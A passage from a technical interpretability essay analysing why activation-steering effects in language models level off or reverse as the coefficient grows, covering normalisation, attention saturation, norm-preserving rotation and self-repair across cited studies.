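This yields two predictions for tasks with two answers. First, normalisation acting on the direct path can reverse the curve only if the model already preferred the steered answer, because A is positive only when the starting probability is above 50%. Second, it cannot push that answer's probability back below 50%, because f stays positive whenever A and B are both positive. If v is not quite perpendicular to h, the peak shifts, and the curve can also peak for an answer that starts just below 50%. The first prediction could easily be tested by grouping prompts by their starting log-odds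 and plotting a steering curve for each group.

The second prediction limits what this mechanism can explain. In He and colleagues' refusal experiments, refusals of harmful requests peaked and then fell to near zero. If refusing were a choice between two opening tokens, and the feature directly favoured the one that begins a refusal, normalisation alone could explain a partial decline but not a drop to near zero.

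### Features that work through later blocks

The algebra so far counts only the steering vector's direct effect on the output. Many features act mostly through later blocks, which read them and write something else in response. For example, a feature for "this request is harmful" might have little direct effect on any token's logit but cause later blocks to produce a refusal.

Proposition 4.1 implies that a feature's effect on the logits through the later blocks shrinks towards zero as α grows, leaving only the direct effect of v. The later blocks still respond, but their response R(α) has a maximum size, while the final normalisation divides it by a length that grows with α. This conclusion is an inference from the proof, and no one has yet measured the shrinkage along a steering curve.

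Some invented numbers show the shape. Take H = 100 and A = −20, so the prompt mildly opposes the behaviour, and let the direct effect be tiny, B = 0.05. Suppose later blocks respond in proportion to the normalised component along v, adding at most 80 to the readout, and ignore the length their response adds to the stream. Then

f(α) = (−20 + 80·α/√(100² + α²) + 0.05α) / √(100² + α²)

This rises from −0.2 to about 0.3 near α = 130, then falls to 0.11 at α = 1000 and tends to 0.05. The direct path could not have produced a peak here, since A is negative. If v's direct effect were slightly negative, the steered answer would end up less likely than its alternative. Losing the indirect route can thus cause much deeper reversals than the direct path alone, including on prompts where the behaviour was unlikely before steering.

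How much this matters depends on how large the indirect route is at ordinary strengths. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors, one layer at a time, to improve mathematical reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector for the second-to-last layer gave a larger gain than the one for the last layer. Adding the same vector after the final block instead of before it, so that the block could not respond, lowered accuracy to roughly what a last-layer vector achieves. Skipping only the block's attention, so that its MLP could still respond, preserved more than half of the vector's gain, so a good part of the gain came through that one MLP.

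The last-layer vector shows the effect of the direct route alone. It mostly raised the probability of starting the answer with "To", and appending "To" to the prompt gave the unsteered model about three-quarters of the same gain. The vector closed over half of the gap to full training in Qwen, but a last-layer vector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct closed only a modest part of it.

Sinii and colleagues also compared the average change at the model's output for vectors added at different layers. The changes from all layers except the last were similar to one another (cosine similarity of at least 0.75) but not to the change from the last-layer vector (about 0.21). Steering at an earlier layer therefore changes the output quite differently from a vector trained to act there directly.

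Evidence from other models supports this. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, trained fixed vectors to reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning in five Qwen-based models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The vectors worked well at low and middle layers and badly near the output. The training signal was about as strong at late layers as at early ones, so its strength does not explain the difference. Letting a late vector's strength vary with the token improved performance at all four late layers tested, but a constant-strength version with the same number of parameters did not produce this improvement. They suggest that a late vector has too few nonlinear layers after it to turn a constant addition into an effect that depends on context.

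A vector added at a middle layer with a very large coefficient has a similar effect to one added at a late layer. The later blocks still run, but their outputs are too small relative to the vector to matter. The result is worse than with a late vector of ordinary size, because the prompt's relative contribution has shrunk as well.

Neither experiment tested a range of coefficients, so they show that the indirect route is large at ordinary strengths but not that it fades as α grows. A direct test would split the steered logits at each α into the part from αv and the part from R(α). If the inference is right, the part from R(α) should peak and then decline.

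### Longer streams in later layers

The relevant H differs between blocks. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, the length of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold in total. Most other models show long phases of similar exponential growth, although in a few the length falls in some layers. The first token is an exception because its vector is very long from early on.

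Normalisation may explain why the stream grows from layer to layer. To erase something from the stream, a block would have to write its exact opposite, but the block receives only the normalised stream, from which the original length is hard to recover. Writing new information at a larger scale is easier, because the next normalisation then shrinks everything written earlier. This explanation is consistent with the attention weights of GPT-2 XL, which grow in size across layers at about the same rate as the stream.

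*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple argument for why later blocks need larger outputs. If L layers each write an independent random vector of length one, the sum has an expected squared length of L, so a further layer must write a vector of length about √L to overwrite that sum. By the same geometry, if each layer's output is perpendicular to the stream, it must be about 30% as long as the stream to lengthen it by 4.5%.

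The outputs of later blocks do not always grow in proportion to the residual stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured the size of each layer's output relative to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B and found that this ratio drops sharply near the middle of the model and stays low until the last few layers. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) found that the stream in standard models can become up to 120 times as long as in otherwise comparable models built to avoid this growth, and argues that the extra length makes it harder for later layers to change the stream much. Adding a long steering vector creates the same difficulty for every block after it.

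Because the residual stream grows with depth, a fixed αv is a smaller dose in later layers. Suppose a vector is added at layer 20 of GPT-2 XL with a dose of 1, so that the next block receives a component of 0.71 along v. By layer 41 the ordinary stream is 2.5 times as long, so if the later blocks write what they normally would, the dose falls to 0.4 and the component to 0.37. Raising the component at layer 41 to 0.71 requires an α 2.5 times as large. At that α, the component at the block right after layer 20 is 0.93, and raising α further barely increases it.

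Different parts of the model therefore saturate at different coefficients. The blocks just after the steered layer saturate first, while the direct effect on the output is still growing nearly in proportion to α. The curve could bend early, as the indirect effect through those blocks flattens, and then rise more slowly. The η in the peak formula is therefore the dose at the output, which is usually smaller than the dose papers report for the steered layer.

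### A coefficient of 2,000 in GPT-2 XL

In a 2023 experiment, researchers subtracted GPT-2 XL's activations for the word "Calm" from those for "Anger" and added the difference to the residual stream before layer 20. The difference was nearly as long as the residual stream, so the coefficient is roughly the length of the added vector relative to the stream. At a coefficient of 10, the completions became angrier. At 2,000, the model still wrote readable sentences that continued the story in the prompt, which seems at first to contradict the idea that very large steering vectors overwhelm the prompt.

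Normalisation partly explains why the effect levels off, because it caps the component along v. At a dose of 20, the normalised component is already 0.999, so increasing the coefficient a hundredfold barely changes what a later block receives.

The text stayed readable partly because the steering vector covered only two positions near the start of the prompt. Proposition 4.1, under which the prompt would have no influence left, requires a non-zero vector at every position, so it does not apply here. At the two steered positions, the steering vector determined the next-token prediction, but the model never used that prediction because the prompt already supplied the next token. All other positions kept their own residual streams. The steered positions could affect them only through attention, which works on normalised vectors, so the disturbance that reached them was also bounded.

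The same experimenters found a vector that broke the text at a coefficient of only 100. It was the difference between "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly", and they could not explain why it failed when the anger vector did not. One likely reason is that the vector overwrote most of the prompt, since the longer sentence has seven words and the prompt had eight. Nobody seems to have tested this, for instance by applying the wedding vector to fewer positions.

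Most later studies add the vector at every position, including those the model generates. The readable text at a coefficient of 2,000 therefore can't be used to predict how steering will behave at large coefficients in those studies, but it does show that the vector's length alone doesn't necessarily destroy a model's output.

### Steering without changing the length

Adding a steering vector both rotates and lengthens the residual stream. If the extra length causes the damage at high coefficients, a method that only rotates the stream should avoid it, which is one motivation for norm-preserving steering. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) describes additive methods' sensitivity to the size of the added vector as a critical drawback. In *Angular Steering* (2025), Vu and Nguyen instead rotate the activation within a fixed two-dimensional plane, which leaves its components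 outside that plane unchanged and allows rotations of more than 180°.

Rotation does not remove the peak in the readout. If the state turns from h towards a perpendicular v by an angle θ, the same readout as before becomes

f(θ) = (A/H)·cos θ + B·sin θ

Additive steering is the special case of rotation where θ = arctan(α/H), which never reaches 90°. With A = 60, B = 0.8 and H = 100, the peak is still 1.0, at an angle of 53°. With A = −60, addition approaches 0.8 but never reaches it, while rotation peaks at 1.0 at 127° and then falls. A norm-preserving method can therefore exceed the limit of addition on such prompts, but it introduces a reversal that addition would not cause.

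Aparin and Gaintseva made the most careful comparison of the two approaches. They steered seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, three-quarters of the way through their layers, on truthfulness, toxicity and two sentiment datasets. They found that direction carries the concept in all 28 combinations of model and dataset.

They then tested whether restoring the steered stream to its original length makes steering safer. With a fixed coefficient, restoring the length had little effect on the target behaviour or on perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy). In a second comparison, they chose the coefficient separately for each token so that every steered vector had the same cosine γ with the steering direction. At high γ, the length-preserving version had much higher perplexity and lower scores on a general knowledge test than the version that kept its extra length.

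To test the effect of length alone, they fixed γ and multiplied the steered vector by a constant β, where β = 1 preserves the original length. The perplexities below are multiples of the unsteered model's. The last two columns give the average change in the target behaviour, in percentage points.

| γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Behaviour, β = 1.0 | Behaviour, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
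| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At γ = 0.7, making the vector 20% longer than the original (β = 1.2) cut perplexity by almost half, and this length gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 runs. The 70-billion-parameter model was more fragile, but lengthening the vector again helped, lowering perplexity from 453 times its normal value at β = 1 to 282 times at β = 1.2.

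The steering effect rises and then falls with γ even at β = 1, where the steered vector is no longer than the original. This is strong evidence against excess length as the cause of the damage. Perplexity depends far more on the angle than on β, rising from 1.1 to 151.8 times normal as γ increases from 0.1 to 0.7. With perplexity that high, the fall in the steering effect is better described as breakdown than as reversal.

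Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that length gives a token room to represent things, so that a strongly steered vector needs to be longer to fit the concept alongside everything else. Normalisation makes this hard to sustain in its simple form, because the next block receives the same input whatever β is. In fact, if every position is scaled by the same β, multiplying the steered stream by β has exactly the same effect on the output as dividing everything that later blocks write by β:

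βh + F = β·(h + F/β)

Here h is the steered stream and F is the output of the next block, which β does not change. The next normalisation removes the factor β in front, and the same argument applies at each later block. Setting β to 1.2 therefore has the same effect as reducing the output of every later block by a sixth.

On this reading of the table, the later blocks' output is useful at small angles, where turning it down raises perplexity slightly. At large angles, turning it down helps a great deal, which suggests that much of the damage comes from what these blocks output when they receive an unusual direction. This is an inference from the algebra, not a claim that Aparin and Gaintseva make, but it would also explain why the extra length from additive steering can limit the damage.

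Their check on the rest of the vector also suggests that direction matters. Holding both the length and γ fixed, they turned the remaining part of the steered vector 0.2 radians (11°) away from its original direction. Perplexity rose by a further 22% on average, with the largest increases, up to 43%, when they turned it towards directions in which activations normally vary most. The content that the model loses as the steered vector turns away from h therefore matters even when the concept is at the intended strength.

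It is unclear why lengthening the vector helps so much at a fixed angle when restoring its length changed almost nothing in the comparison with an ordinary fixed coefficient. The first token may explain the difference. Its vector is often so long that a fixed α hardly turns it, whereas using the same γ for every token turns it as far as the rest. Many attention heads rely on the first token, so turning it may cause part of the damage in the table. If so, the table overstates the damage that the same average angle would do under ordinary additive steering. The experiments also used only one depth per model and no β above 1.2, so they do not show where extra length stops helping.

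## How steering changes attention, and whether attention saturates

Each attention head has its own softmax, which could flatten a steering curve independently of normalisation. The conjecture is that a large steering vector drives a head's scores so far apart that almost all of its attention goes to one token. The head would then stop responding to further increases in the coefficient.

Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is higher by g. The first token's weight is then a = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), and it rises with g at the rate a(1 − a). At g = 0 the weight is 50% and the rate is 0.25. At g = 5 the weight is 99.3% and the rate is 0.0066. At g = 10 the rate is 0.00005, more than 5,000 times lower than at g = 0. The rate is equally low when the weight is near zero, so a token with almost no weight needs a large increase in score before its weight rises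 noticeably.

The softmax can therefore saturate, but whether steering pushes it that far depends on where the vector enters the model.

### Adding the vector to the queries

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, add steering vectors inside attention heads, with separate coefficients for the queries and the values. If they add λr to a head's query, the ratio between the weights Aᵢ and Aⱼ of any two tokens becomes

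(Aᵢ / Aⱼ) · exp( λ r·(kᵢ − kⱼ) / √d′ )

Here kᵢ and kⱼ are the two tokens' keys and d′ is the number of entries in a key. The gap between the two scores grows in proportion to λ, without limit. As λ increases, all the attention goes to the token whose key aligns best with r and the head's output settles at that token's value, so the conjecture is correct for this kind of steering.

The same formula can also produce a reversal. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and −2, and each unit of λ adds 0, 1 and 2 to those scores. The second token's attention weight is 12% at λ = 0, 58% at λ = 3 and 2% at λ = 8. It first gains attention from the first token and then loses it to the third. If the steered behaviour depended on information at the second token, the behaviour would rise and then fall too.

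Adding one vector to every key has no such effect. It raises all the scores from a given query by the same amount, and a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, extend this argument to a vector added to a head's normalised input, which reaches the queries and keys together. If r_q and r_k are the vector's images in query space and key space, the score of token j changes by

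( λ q·r_k + λ r_q·kⱼ + λ² r_q·r_k ) / √d′

Only the middle term depends on j, so the other two cancel in the gaps between scores. Attention scores are quadratic in the residual stream, but the quadratic term is the same for every key, so the gaps grow linearly with the steering coefficient.

Adding the same vector to every value shifts the head's output by exactly that vector, whatever the attention pattern, because the attention weights sum to one. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes that changing the value at one position doesn't affect the contributions of other positions, whereas changing one attention score alters every weight through the softmax.

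Torop and colleagues measured how strongly they could apply each kind of steering to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For three behaviours, the limit was the largest coefficient at which a judge model found no more than 3% of responses ungrammatical or incoherent. For a fourth, truthfulness, they used the best-performing coefficient instead. The limits for queries were three to eight times as high as those for values. Steering the head's input had about the same limit as steering the values, and they prove that steering the input is equivalent to steering queries and values with one shared coefficient. When a vector is added to both, the damage to the text therefore seems to come mainly through the values, at coefficients that would leave the text coherent if only the queries were steered.

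### Adding the vector to the residual stream

Most steering adds the vector to the residual stream instead, so as αv grows, normalisation shrinks the differences between tokens. The attention limit below is a derivation that builds on the bounded-output argument of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, and no experiment has confirmed it.

Assume that the stream has the same length H at every position, that v has length one and is perpendicular to all the unsteered vectors, and that the scores do not depend on position. Let C be the gap between two tokens' scores before steering. Let S be the gap the head would produce if the state at the current position pointed entirely along v while the two tokens stayed as they were. After αv has been added at every position, the query and both keys are each divided by a length that has grown by a factor of √(1 + η²), where η = α/H is the relative dose. The vector's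 contribution to the keys cancels, as before, and the gap becomes

g(η) = (C + ηS) / (1 + η²)

If the researcher steers only the current position, earlier tokens keep their original keys, and the gap between two of those tokens is (C + ηS)/√(1 + η²). If the researcher instead adds the vector directly to the queries after projection, at a matching strength, the gap is C + ηS. The table gives the gap and the weight on the preferred token in all three cases, for C = 3 and S = 4.

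| Relative dose η | Added to the queries | Added to the stream at the current position | Added to the stream at every position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 (95.3%) | 3.0 (95.3%) | 3.0 (95.3%) |
| 0.5 | 5.0 (99.3%) | 4.5 (98.9%) | 4.0 (98.2%) |
| 1 | 7.0 (99.9%) | 4.9 (99.3%) | 3.5 (97.1%) |
| 3 | 15.0 (100%) | 4.7 (99.1%) | 1.5 (81.8%) |
| 10 | 43.0 (100%) | 4.3 (98.6%) | 0.4 (60.5%) |
| Limit | ∞ (100%) | 4.0 (98.2%) | 0 (50%) |

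All three cases start with the same slope but have different limits at large coefficients. Query steering fixes attention on one token. Steering the current position leads to a fixed pattern set by v. Steering every position spreads attention evenly, because all the keys become the same. In this last case, attention becomes insensitive to content because the inputs to the softmax no longer differ, even though the softmax is in its most responsive range. This is the opposite of the reason given in the conjecture.

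The gap in the last column peaks early. In general, the peak is at

η = (√(C² + S²) − C) / S

for positive S. If the head had no preference before steering (C = 0), this is a dose of exactly 1. If it already preferred the token that steering favours, the peak comes sooner. If it preferred the other token, the peak comes later: with C = −3 and S = 4, the favoured token's weight rises from 5% to 73% at a dose of 2 and then drifts back towards 50%. A behaviour that depended on attention to that token could reverse while the direct effect of v was still growing.

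Normalisation also weakens attention sooner than it weakens the direct path. At a dose of 1, the component along h is still 0.71 of its unsteered value, but the original score gap C has fallen to half of its unsteered value because it depends on both a query and a key. The more realistic doses estimated earlier, about 0.8 for Llama and 1.2 for Qwen, are therefore large enough for this effect to matter in the blocks just after the steered layer.

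At very large α, the value vectors also become nearly the same at every position, so averaging them gives nearly the same output whatever the attention pattern is. The head then writes a fixed vector determined by v.

Something similar happens in some unsteered models, where a few tokens, often including the first, develop enormous values in a handful of entries of the residual stream. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that these tokens' vectors start out different but point in nearly the same direction once the large values appear. Normalisation then turns them into almost the same vector, which erases most of the information about which token each one was. Adding a large steering vector at every position should do the same to the whole prompt.

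### Exceptions to the even spread

Position encoding is the most general exception. Many models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so even identical keys get different scores depending on their distance from the query. In the large-coefficient limit, attention would depend on distance but not on content, and it need not be uniform. A vector added to every key before the rotation also no longer cancels exactly. Torop and colleagues leave position encoding out of their proof but say the argument extends to it with minor changes.

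The first token is another exception, because many heads use it as an attention sink, a default place for attention that isn't used elsewhere. In standard GPT-2 models, the first token's vector is close to ten times as long as the others, according to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). A dose of 3 at an ordinary position is therefore a dose of about 0.3 at the first token. The component along v is 0.95 at the ordinary positions but only 0.29 at the first, so the first token keeps most of its own key while the other keys converge. Depending on the head and on v, attention could concentrate on the first token or shift away from it. The first token's key converges with the others only when αv is much longer than the first token's vector, and never does if the researcher leaves the first position unsteered, as He and colleagues did in their refusal experiments.

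However, vector length doesn't fully explain attention sinks. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* also examined GPT-2 models adapted to run without LayerNorm, where the first token's vector is about as long as the others. Its results suggest that attention heads in these models may still somewhat prefer the first position.

Some models, including Qwen3, also normalise the queries and keys inside each head. This caps the attention scores, so a vector added to the queries before that step cannot increase the differences between scores without limit. Normalisation can also keep attention sensitive to content under residual-stream steering. If a head's key matrix maps the steering vector v to almost nothing, the keys still contain mostly information about the tokens, but at a smaller scale. Normalising the keys restores their length and the differences between them.

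### Freezing the attention pattern

Preventing steering from changing attention patterns directly tests how much those patterns matter. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) did this for one behaviour, refusal, in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. The steering added a contrastive direction at one layer per model, at every position, including those the model generated.

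For each new token, they first ran the model without steering and saved the attention weights at every layer. They then ran it on the same text with steering, replaced the steered attention weights with the saved ones, and picked the most likely next token. The steering vector could still change the values, the MLPs and the output, but not where any head attended. In a second experiment, they froze the values in the same way and let the attention weights change.

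Freezing the attention weights reduced steering performance by 8.83% on average (3% to 15% across models and test sets), while freezing the values reduced it by 64%. Steering thus worked through the attention blocks mostly by changing what information the heads copied, and much less by changing which tokens they attended to.

Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues helps explain the difference. They removed only the steering vector's own contribution to the values, leaving the changes that earlier steered blocks had made. This caused a 47% loss, almost three-quarters of the loss from freezing the values entirely. A head's value and output matrices turn the steering vector into another vector, whose direction does not depend on the prompt. Since the attention weights sum to one, the head writes roughly this vector wherever it attends, although one head in Gemma writes against the steered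 concept. Removing the steering vector's direct input to the MLPs caused a 45% loss. These losses overlap, so they can't be added together.

Freezing attention weakened the steering effect in all six combinations of model and test set. If changes in attention were limiting the effect, preventing them should have strengthened it. The changes therefore helped slightly at the steering strength tested, which is evidence against attention as a cause of saturation at that strength.

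The small average loss is limited evidence because steering had succeeded on at least 97% of prompts in one of the two test sets, so the log-odds could have fallen considerably without changing the success rate much. The experiment also tests only one behaviour at an ordinary steering strength, and does not measure how the effect changes as the strength increases.

Sinii and colleagues reached a similar result for mathematical reasoning. They fed the vector trained for the second-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B into one projection of one head at a time in the final block. Feeding it into any single query or key projection made little difference, but feeding it into one particular head's value projection recovered the part of the gain lost when the vector skipped the attention block. A vector trained to act just after that attention block did equally well.

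The result in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was less clear. About 70% of the gain remained when the vector skipped the final attention block, but no single projection or head accounted for the rest. Several heads may have produced it jointly, possibly through changes in their attention patterns. A vector trained to act after the attention block again matched the original, so steering could produce the full gain without acting through that block, even if the original vector did.

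Other tasks may depend more on where the model looks. Torop and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards truthful answers, with the following results:

| Steering | Multiple-choice accuracy | Open answers both true and informative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 46.1% |
| Values | 79.0% | 83.1% |
| Queries | 84.4% | 65.8% |

They suggest that query steering did better on multiple choice because the prompt contained both the correct and the incorrect answer, so shifting attention between them was useful. On such tasks, freezing attention could weaken steering far more than it did for refusal.

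### Attention drawn away from important tokens

Changes in attention can also damage abilities unrelated to the steered behaviour. Luo and colleagues studied this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-9B-IT by adding contrastive vectors to the queries. They defined each head's focus tokens as the smallest set that together received 80% of its attention. In contexts of about 250 tokens, this set usually had fewer than 30 tokens.

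Steering moved attention from the focus tokens to the other tokens, an effect called attention rerouting, and the focus tokens lost steadily more as the coefficient grew. At λ = 4, with a vector for power-seeking, they lost at least 10 percentage points of attention in 31% of cases and at least 25 points in 10%, counting each head at each generated token as one case. We can't tell from these figures whether the attention went to a single token, as in the one-hot limit, or spread over many. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) reports that, in a task of planning routes across a grid, steering queries towards short paths redistributed attention across the interior cells.

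Steering can cause errors that a check for coherence would often miss. In one example, the prompt gave the price of a pizza delivery as $15 and asked for the total with a tip, but the steered model replied fluently that the price was not provided. On 100 school mathematics problems, steering at λ = 5 lowered accuracy from 75% to 53%, and 11% of the responses wrongly claimed that information was missing.

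Query steering works only by changing attention, so the simplest remedy, removing every part of the steering vector that changes attention, would also remove the steering effect. Removing the directions that accounted for just 20% of the variation between keys eliminated most of the effect.

Luo and colleagues therefore developed a more selective method, key-orthogonal projection. For each head, they collect the differences between the keys of focus tokens and those of other tokens on ordinary tasks. They find the few directions that account for 90% of the size of these differences and remove those directions from the steering vector. The vector can then still shift attention among the focus tokens, but it can draw much less attention away from them. They apply this only to the 20% of heads where the original vector would disturb attention most. Across their benchmarks, the method cut the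 loss of ability by a factor of five to seven and kept over 95% of the steering effect.

They steered only those high-risk heads in Llama towards truthfulness, using each of the vector's two parts alone. Ability is the average accuracy on a commonsense test and a mathematics test.

| Vector added | Truthfulness | Ability | Cases losing at least 10 points of focus attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 | – |
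| Full vector | 54.5 | 43.8 | 48.2% |
| Part the method keeps | 53.5 | 66.9 | 11.8% |
| Part the method removes | 47.8 | 54.5 | 33.4% |
| Removed part, lengthened to match the kept part | 52.3 | 28.2 | 56.5% |

The kept part produced 88% of the gain in truthfulness with 21% of the loss in ability. The comparison at equal length is the most informative because it rules out that the method works merely by shortening the vector. At that length, both parts improved truthfulness by similar amounts, but the removed part reduced ability far more. This is good causal evidence that drawing attention away from focus tokens harms ability under query steering.

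As the coefficient rose, the steering scores increased until they levelled off, while ability kept falling, in two cases almost to zero. If the loss of attention to the focus tokens had been limiting the steering effect, preventing that loss with the projection should have raised the maximum score, but it lowered the maximum slightly. These results are therefore not evidence that rerouting attention causes saturation. Attention shifts among the focus tokens could still saturate, since the method does not alter those shifts.

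Rerouting has a larger effect on the steered behaviour itself when the context is long. Luo and colleagues steered Llama to put its answers in quotation marks while it searched a long text for a particular fact. With ordinary query steering, compliance fell from 88.5% at 1,000 tokens to 36.4% at 16,000, while with the projection it fell only from 84.6% to 71.6%. The softmax probably explains why longer contexts reduce compliance. Having 16 times as many irrelevant tokens with the same scores lowers the odds of attending to a relevant token as much as reducing that token's score by 2.8 would. The steering curve may therefore bend at a different coefficient on long prompts than on short ones.

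None of this transfers directly to the residual stream, where the vector changes queries, keys, values and MLP outputs at the same time. Luo and colleagues leave that case to future work. It also seems that no published experiment freezes attention at coefficients beyond the peak of a steering curve. Such an experiment could repeat Cheng and colleagues' procedure at every coefficient, once with the attention weights from the unsteered model and once with those from the peak. If the fall beyond the peak disappeared with the weights from the peak, later changes in attention would be causing it. Measuring how concentrated attention is at each coefficient would also help, because it should sharpen under the conjecture, while differences based on content should fade under the derivation for steering at every position.

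## Whether later layers cancel the steering vector

A vector added to the residual stream stays there unless a later block writes its opposite, which later blocks may do at least in part. When researchers remove a component of a model, the output often changes less than expected because later components partly compensate, an effect known as self-repair. If the same components also offset an added vector, and offset a larger share of it as it grows, the steering effect could level off or reverse.

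### Removing part of a model

Researchers first observed self-repair in GPT-2 Small, where "backup heads" took over when the attention heads that normally did a particular task were disabled. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) then measured it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. On each prompt, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on an unrelated prompt and recorded the change in the logit of the model's top answer.

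In most cases the logit fell by less than the layer's direct effect, which is what the layer's output adds to the logit if nothing else in the model responds. This was partly because a later attention layer contributed more to the answer than before, and some late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. At middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the loss. The compensation was roughly proportional to the loss, and a straight-line fit at layer 23 of 32 explained 92% of the variance in compensation.

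Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, later components compensated for almost none of the removed head's effect, and on others they overcompensated.

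They illustrate one mechanism, anti-erasure, with a simple example. An early component P adds x to a logit, and a later component N responds to P by adding −0.7x, so the net contribution is 0.3x. Deleting P removes its x and also N's −0.7x, because N no longer has anything to respond to. The logit therefore falls by 0.3x rather than x, and the 0.7x difference counts as self-repair.

In real models, a few MLP neurons often provide much of this compensation. The last MLP in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 11,008 neurons. When Rushing and Nanda removed one attention head, the most active compensating neuron alone made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The compensating neurons changed from prompt to prompt.

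Normalisation also contributes to self-repair. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the removal, and no later block responds, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in the head's direct effect)

If S/S′ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.2 logits to a token's 10-logit lead over another. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this as a rough figure because it covers only the 2% of tokens on which each head mattered most, and they had to limit each token's share to between 0% and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating the average.

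### From removing to adding

These mechanisms do not all carry over to steering, which adds something to the stream instead of taking something away.

The normalisation effect carries over to steering with its sign reversed, because an added vector lengthens the residual stream and normalisation then shrinks the existing logits. This effect also produces the peak described in the section on normalisation, so treating it as self-repair too would count it twice.

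Anti-erasure also applies to steering, provided that N responds to an added vector as it responds to P. If steering adds x to the logit, N subtracts 0.7x and the net effect is 0.3x. This holds at every coefficient, so the curve is still a straight line, with 30% of the slope. Proportional compensation therefore weakens steering but does not make it level off. It also does not reduce the accuracy of predictions based on the gradient at α = 0, such as those Guo and colleagues tested, because the gradient already includes the response of later blocks.

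Later layers can make the steering effect level off or reverse only if they cancel a larger share of the vector's effect as the coefficient grows. Suppose the vector directly adds Bα to the log-odds, where α is the coefficient, and later layers subtract C(α). The net effect, Bα − C(α), levels off only where the slope of C has risen to B, and falls only where that slope exceeds B.

Backup heads are the least likely to apply to steering, because they become active when an earlier head fails to produce its usual effect, and adding a vector doesn't cause that failure. A backup head that normally contributes something might contribute less if steering already produces the same effect, but the most it can remove is its own normal contribution.

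Rushing and Nanda also ran a small experiment that is closer to steering, in which they added a head's output to the residual stream that the same head reads, at one, three and five times its normal size. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less to the correct token, and the reduction was proportional to the amount added. This is direct evidence that a component can offset an addition as well as a removal, and that the offset can be proportional, which lowers the slope without bending the curve. Other heads contributed more, and Rushing and Nanda don't report which response is more common.

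### Layers that oppose the layer before them

Self-repair experiments interfere with the model, so they can't show whether later layers cancel anything in normal operation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that later layers do cancel some of what earlier layers add. They recorded what each layer adds to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text and compared the directions of these additions. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's addition tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. For two independent random vectors in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, even −0.1 would be six standard deviations below the average. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. In the five families, the pattern was strongest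 in the first two-thirds of the layers. It was absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer's output causes the next layer's opposition by rescaling that output in Llama 3.1 8B before the next layer received it. The opposition grew almost linearly as they scaled the output from zero to double its original size. It began to weaken when they added more than about twice the original output. They suggest that the opposition saturates, and that a steering vector may have to exceed this limit before it has much effect. This would help explain why researchers have sometimes had to amplify an SAE feature to ten times its highest observed activation.

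If they are right, the steering curve starts out shallow and becomes steeper once the opposition is exhausted. This is the reverse of saturation.

Patrawala and colleagues measured the weakening at large multiples as a cosine between the two layers' outputs, so it doesn't clearly show that the second layer cancels less of the first. The cosine can move toward zero because the second layer writes more in unrelated directions, even if it also writes more against the first layer.

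Whether the next layer cancels a steering vector also depends on the vector's direction. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how a layer responds to small changes in its input. If it responds to a change Δ by writing λΔ, then (1 + λ)Δ is left in the residual stream. A λ of −1 cancels the change, 0 leaves it alone and 0.5 increases it by half. They measured λ along the fifty directions in which the previous layer's output was largest, which together accounted for at least 15% of that output's variance. The values clustered around −1 and 0.5 in pairs of layers that opposed each other, and around 0 in other pairs.

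The next layer therefore almost erases some directions and amplifies others, and you can't tell which will happen from a feature's label. An SAE trained on one layer may well pick up features that the next layer routinely removes. Steering with such a feature would do little at small coefficients, even if its label were correct. Patrawala and colleagues propose choosing steering directions that the next layer leaves unchanged, but they did not test this. If a direction had λ below −1, the next layer would flip its sign, but this would happen at every coefficient, including the smallest, so it would not produce a curve that rises and then reverses.

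### Plateaus at small doses

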